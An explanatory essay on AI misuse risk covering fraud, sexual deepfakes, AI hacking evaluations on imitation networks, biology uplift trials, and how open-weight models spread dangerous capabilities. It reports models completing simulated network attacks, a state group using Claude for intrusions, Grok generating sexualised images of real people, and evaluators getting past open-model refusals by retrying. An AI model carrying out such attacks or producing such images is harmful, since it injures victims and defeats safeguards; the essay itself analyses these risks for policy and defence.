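AI seems most likely to increase fraud by raising the number of attempts. The costliest type in the FBI's figures is cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which victims lost $7.2 billion in 2025. Organised gangs in Southeast Asia run much of it, and force victims of human trafficking to spend weeks winning people's trust online. A chatbot could hold many of these conversations, so a gang could approach far more people with the same number of workers. In the formula for expected harm, attempts would rise while the harm per success stayed about the same.

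Individual losses can still be large. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. But fraud is a diffuse harm, and even this exceptional loss equals only about 3 percent of the AI-related losses the FBI recorded in 2025.

Prosecutors can use existing laws against fraud committed with AI. American wire fraud law covers schemes to take money by deception over the phone or internet, whatever tools the swindler used. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices also apply to AI-generated voices. Britain has put more of the cost on banks. Since October 2024 they have usually had to reimburse customers tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. As Shavell's analysis would suggest, this works best where the party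 that pays is solvent and can reduce the risk, which a bank can do by delaying suspicious payments.

### Sexual deepfakes

Money is a poor measure of the harm from sexual deepfakes, which people use to humiliate, blackmail or control someone. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sexual blackmail in 2025. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of them and lost about $1.3 million, or about $115 each, but some teenagers have killed themselves after such threats. The FBI doesn't say how many of the blackmailers used fake images.

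Surveys give a better idea of how many people have been victims. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes during the previous year. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 6 percent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Both figures depend on what young people knew and were willing to tell a researcher.

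Counts of reports can also mislead by overstating misuse. The American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in material it collected for training AI. The increase is therefore very weak evidence of how many people were making new deepfakes.

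One product can cause a lot of this harm quickly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI, which develops Grok, then restricted the feature. The harm still came from a vast number of separate acts, but one company could have prevented most of them with better safeguards.

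The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise those that don't. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult was already a crime, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one or ask someone else to. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such deepfakes a crime.

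These laws are probably better at deterring people who make deepfakes than serial numbers are at deterring a suicidal gunman, because many of these people are classmates or former partners who have something to lose and whom the victim can often identify. But the takedown rule applies only after an image is published, and a victim may have to send requests to many sites. Anyone can also use an open-weight model to make the images in private, where no platform would detect them.

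### Hacking ranges from stolen passwords to power cuts

Most hacking reported to the FBI resembles fraud in scale. Phishing, or tricking people into giving away passwords or other details, was the most common complaint in 2025, with 191,561 cases and an average reported loss of about $1,100. But a few attacks have done millions of times as much damage. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

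Complaint figures miss much of the damage from rare, large attacks. The FBI recorded only $32 million in 2025 losses from ransomware, a type of program that locks victims' computers until they pay. The FBI warns that this figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and that some victims report no amount at all. That year, one cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost the country £1.9 billion, about 80 times the FBI's ransomware total.

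Estimates of worldwide damage are therefore rough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes what organisations spend on defence but leaves out stolen trade secrets. The paper treats the losses reported to the FBI as a lower bound.

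Hackers have killed very few people so far. An attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 cut off about 230,000 customers for up to six hours, with no known deaths. In 2025 a London hospital trust concluded that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to one patient's death. A long power cut in winter, or a failure at many hospitals at once, could kill far more. No attack of that size has happened yet, so there is no past case from which to estimate the death toll.

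Shared software can turn many small attacks into one large event. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies over a year and each company loses $1 million. Specialists can help the companies one after another, and customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. If the criminals instead use one flaw to enter all 1,000 on the same day, the direct loss is still $1 billion, but there are too few specialists to help every company at once, and the companies' suppliers may be unable to operate too. The harm from an AI model that finds such flaws therefore depends heavily on which software contains them.

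### Two tests on imitation company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built an imitation company network called "The Last Ones" to measure whether AI could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack's 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and must plan, carry information from one step to the next and recover from mistakes.

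In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In a second round, described in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

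With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could easily be chance. The change from none to several is much more convincing, especially as the newer Mythos Preview also solved a second network, modelled on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The network was an easy target because AISI had deliberately left a route through it, no security staff were watching, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

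AISI therefore spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately built-in way through. It published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The costs and times below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Network | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
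|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, first round | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, second round | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

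The fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reports that both successful models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier exercises. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

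The price may matter as much as the success rate. If real networks were as easy to hack as Zero Energy, a criminal with $10,000 could attack about 60 of them. But the test doesn't show that they are. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but again no security team, and was smaller than most companies' networks. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords.

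AISI also tested the models with their hacking safeguards switched off. OpenAI sells the public a version with stricter limits, and most customers would not get the same help. But AISI considers the results a conservative estimate of the models' abilities.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on the easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks, which Irregular calls "Elite".

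### Finding a flaw and using it

To break into well-maintained software, an attacker has to find an unknown flaw and then write a program that exploits it. These are different skills, and many flaws are too difficult to exploit. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was so good at both finding and exploiting flaws that the company would give access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

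The research group Epoch AI checked this against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The difference matters for the risk profile because a model that mainly helps with exploitation makes known flaws more dangerous, especially for organisations that are slow to install updates. A model that finds new flaws in common software could threaten even organisations that update promptly.

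A case in October 2026 showed how large the second danger could be. PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit it and reported two critical flaws, and PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), many people feared that attackers would use AI to write working attacks before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

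By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Five days is too short to rule out quiet break-ins, and a skilled spy would avoid being noticed. Even so, the worst outcome had not happened. Defenders found the flaws first and could send a fix to the whole world at once, which nobody can do for people exposed to a new virus.

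### What attackers have done with AI

Real attacks have been less impressive than the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including exploring networks and writing attack code, but the group succeeded in only a small number of cases. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

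In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Recent targets include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

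The attackers use programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security testers developed many of these programs for legitimate work. The NCSC says attackers combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent one, Artex.

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical hacker. AI let them work faster, search more thoroughly and attack more targets for less money. It also made them noisy and easy for a security team to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. The NCSC believes that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it saw with ordinary good practice.

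This evidence fits a rise in diffuse harm. The two Astra models in AISI's test did original research on an unmonitored network, while criminals mostly used cheaper models to look for unsecured systems. The test results may therefore predict what ordinary attackers will be able to do if they get models of the same quality, but they don't describe what attackers are doing now.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also predicts larger, AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. This infrastructure includes power, water and transport, and much of it depends on old equipment that operators can't easily update. Such attacks would not necessarily cause mass casualties. To cause lasting damage, an attacker who breaks into a utility's office network must also understand the particular plant, get past its safety systems and be willing to accept the consequences. Governments are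 far better equipped to do this than ordinary criminals, who usually prefer victims that can pay.

### Biology: tests of knowledge and tests at the bench

Nobody is known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon made with AI's help, so researchers study *uplift*, how much more a person can do with an AI model than with existing tools. The simplest method is to ask the model questions. In 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own fields.

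A model can score well on a test even if a novice couldn't use its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks they could do at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 out of 1. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where novices without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53), a difference too small to mean much.

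Making a biological weapon also takes manual skill, which scientists usually learn by practising beside someone experienced. The most direct evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. All attempted five laboratory tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the trial was investigator-blinded.

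AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, but even this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

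The trial offers only limited reassurance about the models of mid-2025, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the increase. When Hong pooled results across the tasks, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

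That range becomes much wider when a project has several steps. If five steps were independent and AI multiplied the chance of passing each by 1.4, the chance of passing all five would be about 5 times as high. At the low end of the range, it would fall by more than three-quarters, and at the high end it would be over 120 times as high. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and no chance can exceed 100 percent. There was no sign in the trial that the models of 2025 could give laboratory skills to another 10 percent of science graduates, as Righetti's scenario assumes. But the participants were novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less than they did.

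The models have also changed since then. In the summer of 2025 no model could finish AISI's 32-step network attack, and by November 2026 one could reliably break into a much harder network. Progress in hacking doesn't translate directly into progress in lab work, where a model can't see or feel what a beginner is doing wrong unless the beginner shows it to the model. But such rapid progress means a trial can be out of date by the time it's published.

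### What the developers concluded

Developers have added safeguards on weaker evidence than a court or a medical regulator would want. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training, so it applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and then with GPT-5 and several later models.

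These decisions don't show that the models can produce a biological attack. A written plan can look good to a grader and still fail in a laboratory, and the Active Site trial suggests that the gap between plans and laboratory results was large in 2025. Waiting for proof would still be a mistake, because the clearest proof would be an attack. Wrongly refusing a question takes up some of a student's or researcher's time, but answering one that should have been refused could very occasionally contribute to an epidemic.

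Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify the evidence on both hacking and biology. For hacking, they had incident records and tests such as AISI's, so they could at least make an illustrative estimate. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support any figure.

### Why there is no record of attacks to learn from

Biological attacks were rare long before AI. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. This attack, the anthrax letters of 2001 and Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts did not involve a disease that spread widely from person to person, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how likely an epidemic is or how many people it would kill.

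A few years without a deliberate epidemic would provide little evidence about the risk, as with technology B. The chance of seeing none in three years is 97 percent at the yearly risk in Righetti's AI scenario and 99.6 percent at his estimate without further help from AI. An equivalent increase in fraud would show up in complaints to the FBI within months.

Ethics and secrecy also limit what researchers can learn. They can ask volunteers to work with harmless material, but they can't recruit people who want to cause an epidemic and watch how far they get. A failed attacker may go unnoticed. Companies can see suspicious questions from users, but often can't tell whether the person asking is a plotter, a student or a novelist. Publishing the details could also help future attackers.

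Estimates of biological harm therefore depend on inference. Researchers measure how well people perform certain tasks, then judge how many people would want to misuse the skill and what harm an outbreak would cause. The measurements have improved considerably since 2024, but both judgments still rest largely on expert opinion.

### Which capabilities fit which profile

Using AI to write deceptive messages, imitate voices or undress people in photographs spreads harm across many victims. Better models would probably mean more victims or larger losses, and governments could see the change and adjust their rules. This would be less true of a deepfake that deceived a government during a military crisis, but the danger there would come from the weapons that government controls.

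Help with making a pathogen that spreads between people may be a catastrophic capability, though there is real doubt about whether AI removes the hardest steps. There is much less doubt about how bad a successful attack could be, since natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people. Ordinary biology teaching does not belong in this category.

The same hacking skill can do very different amounts of harm. A program that finds an unlocked server may let a criminal steal one company's customer list. The same program may open thousands of systems at once if it is used on software that hospitals or power stations share. The damage then depends on how quickly the owners install a fix and on whether the attacker wants money, secrets or destruction. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks above 10 percent within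 five years, even with practical precautions, but their estimate doesn't separate hacking from biological weapons. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused damage equal to about a tenth of the survey's $100 billion threshold without AI, so hacking could plausibly cross that threshold long before it killed close to a million people.

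## How a dangerous AI capability spreads from a few hands to many

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024.

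Over the same period, the best model became far more expensive to build. Both trends can hold because "the best model" is a different model each year. A developer who wants to lead has to buy more chips than last year's leader did, but matching that leader takes fewer. A capability that one company has today may therefore be within reach of dozens in a few years.

### Four ways the cost falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months on average, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the average rate, the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.9 to 4.8.

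Chips also do more computing per dollar over time. Kembery quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

Developers can save more through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook questions written by GPT-3.5, and the Phi models matched rivals that had about twice as many parameters. A company can also distill a competitor's model without permission. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. The claim is unconfirmed, and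 Z.ai did not respond.

Open weights remove the training cost for everyone except the original developer, and so do leaked weights. Meta at first gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but within a week someone had posted the weights online.

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability initially costs $100 million to train. The table shows what it would cost to match that model later.

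| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After four years | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 years |
| Fourfold | $25 million | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 years |

Large companies and governments can spend $100 million on one model. A rich sect like Aum Shinrikyo could have spent $1 million, and a hobbyist might spend $10,000. The threefold and fourfold rows fit the published estimates, but those date from 2024 or earlier. Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help improve algorithms, making smaller models cheaper to train. That could push the rate towards tenfold. Progress could instead hit an unforeseen limit. Newcomers also need data and skilled staff as well as money.

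The table describes the slow route, in which each group trains its own model. A group may need to wait only a few months for another company to publish comparable weights.

### How far open weights lag behind

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's general index of ability between January and May 2026. The estimated lag was six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

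Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar spread within hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on an imitation company network. The overall gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those with secret questions.

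| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| A long attack on a company network | Nearly 7 months |
| Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Various skills, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Various skills, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the lags measured on public tests are probably shorter than the real ones. All these figures also depend on release dates. American companies tend to spend months testing a model before they release it, while Chinese developers use that time to improve theirs, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. If a company finishes a model three months before release and an open-weight rival matches it six months after release, the technical gap is nine months.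 The extra three months help defenders only if the company tells them about the model before releasing it.

A model that trails the best ones by only a short time can still be far less capable. In July 2026, a joint British and American study gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The frontier had jumped that spring, so a model only months behind could lack the newest and most dangerous skills.

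Running a model also gets cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A government that monitored every large data centre would not detect someone running one of these small models at home.

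The figures in the table don't measure help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. Dangerous biological skill also depends on hands-on laboratory practice, so it may spread more slowly than you would expect from test scores.

### How Anthropic's forecast turned out

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made a public prediction about this lag. Anthropic published it on 2 June 2026, two months after restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class" models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

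OpenAI had arguably reached that point already, since GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in April. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at building working attacks. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners, then published the weights.

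Whether GLM-5.3 was Mythos-class depends on the measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. By then the best closed models had reached 171. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) treats GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the threshold.

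Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case. Moonshot released it in October and published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new imitation networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. The two models performed about equally well, although neither completed AISI's hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before.

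Moonshot said it had tried to prevent this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Perhaps it cut too little. Or a long attack may mostly require skill at programming and planning, in which case no developer could remove the hacking ability without making the model worse at ordinary work.

Anthropic was right about the capability and slightly too cautious about the timing. Open weights at this level arrived about five months after the forecast and seven months after Mythos Preview. Whether "many" companies have reached this level is harder to judge, since these results cover only OpenAI, Moonshot and, on some measures, Z.ai. The warning about safeguards also held up. AISI had met little resistance even from unaltered open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the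 refusals with a few more attempts.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates two aims that a rule might have. A *frontier target* concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. For instance, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can keep watching the few companies that own the largest computing clusters, even as the frontier moves. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of skill, such as enough to help a novice hack the power grid. As it gets cheaper to train a model to that level, the rule has to cover smaller and smaller developers. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, a rule that begins with $100 million training projects must cover $10,000 projects within nine years.

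Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Real nuclear accounting has avoided this problem because a bomb still takes kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

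The comparison fits hacking better than biology. Someone who downloads a capable hacking model has most of what an attack requires, while someone with a capable virology model still needs DNA, equipment and practice, which are not getting cheaper nearly as fast. A fixed-capability target for biology can therefore apply partly to physical supplies, where the soil problem is less severe.

Toner instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between frontier models first showing a dangerous capability and most attackers having it. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include DNA screening, vaccines that work against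 many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She describes these ideas as a non-expert's sketch.

In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. The laboratory trial later that year, in which AI made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the work, suggests that the warning came early. An early warning is useful if it leads to vaccines and monitoring that are worth having anyway. But if many warnings come to nothing, officials may ignore a later one that is correct.

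The buffer can also disappear. Toner points out that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also thinks adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once.

### The case for keeping the capability scarce

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. To keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious users, they propose that governments track advanced chips, that developers guard the weights of dangerous models, and that safeguards stop the models from helping with attacks.

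Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this. AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, some groups would attempt them, society can't yet reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people. If nobody can repair the damage afterwards, limiting how many people have the capability is the most direct protection.

Even a temporary restriction can be valuable. Righetti estimated that his scenario for AI and epidemics would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Delaying it by two years would save about 24,000 lives in expectation, even if the capability then spread in full and nobody had used the time to prepare. His estimate is very uncertain, but a delay would still save lives in expectation as long as the risk is real and the restriction works.

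The restriction is hard to make work because it has to take effect before publication, and an American rule would not bind the Chinese companies that develop the strongest open-weight models. The United States therefore has a reason to negotiate with China, and an agreement is easier to imagine because there are few such developers. Chinese companies already take some precautions, such as Z.ai's limited first release and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking data.

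The two sides are closer than they seem. Toner supports limited delays before wide release, and many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, turn out to want a delay of a year or two. She also thinks export controls on chips can realistically limit who trains frontier models, though they are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting to keep terrorists away from such models indefinitely, which she rejects. The main question is therefore how long a restriction can last before it does more harm than good, and whether society can build a defence in that time.

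### What adaptation involves

Bernardi and colleagues provide a way to look for such defences by dividing the path from an AI system to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Measures at the first two stages change the capability or how it spreads. *Adaptation* takes both as given and covers measures at the other three stages. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others prepare for a warmer world.

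The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets. The right-hand column shows the same three kinds of adaptation applied to an engineered virus.

| Kind of measure | Deceptive emails | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff contact details harder to find | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Clean indoor air, so that fewer people are infected |
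| Remedy the damage | Plant false documents among the real ones | Treat patients and vaccinate everyone else |

The effects of these measures can multiply. Suppose a capability spreads to ten times as many people and attempts rise in proportion. If one measure halves the expected harm, the total still rises fivefold. If three measures each halve it, the total rises by only a quarter. Society can then leave more of the technology open, which matters because restrictions such as filtering a model's knowledge of viruses also hinder students and scientists. But the framework only helps people find options, and Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that the measures they list would work.

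Kapoor and Narayanan, whose essay on AI came up in the comparison with encryption, go further and argue that the main strategy should be resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They think many defences belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or a scam, but an email provider can see suspicious messages arriving in thousands of inboxes. They also argue that nonproliferation makes society fragile. If safety depends on a few companies keeping a model secret, one theft or leak could expose everyone, including people who never prepared because they thought the secret was safe.

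That objection is strong against a policy of secrecy alone but weaker against a delay that defenders use to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan's own strategy depends on people acting in time.

### Where resilience is weakest

That can be hard even in software, which should be the easiest case. Project Glasswing's first partners, about 50 organisations, found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks of getting Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the slow part was now verifying the flaws, reporting them and getting fixes installed. So the buffer gave defenders time to find many flaws, but much less time to repair them. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

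A security fix can help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Working alone, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not do the same to Chrome.

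Firefox releases security fixes faster than most software. For 18 fixes that Anthropic examined, the median wait between publication and release was 19 days, and the developers have since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. Business software typically takes many weeks or months to fix.

Lambert gives reasons not to expect disaster from this. An attacker with the Firefox exploit still has to lure people to the page, and finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that the model had changed much. He even argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious flaws followed later in October, including those in PHP. Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and expected an expensive period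 of adjustment. A few quiet weeks are evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but not against the possibility of a rare disaster.

Some defenders can't adapt quickly however much warning they get. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release argues that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. But the same article reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Open weights can therefore strengthen defenders who lack access to the best closed models, if they have staff who know how to use them. Small hospitals and water companies often lack such staff.

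Governments are slow too. The American rules on DNA screening take full effect 11 months after the government issued them, longer than any lag in the table above. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Expecting every government to act promptly and competently to build resilience is as unrealistic as expecting nonproliferation to prevent every leak.

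The hardest cases are threats for which defence takes far longer than attack, such as a new virus. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public 11 months later, which was exceptionally fast. Governments have since backed a goal of producing vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a million-fold in those 100 days if nothing slowed it.

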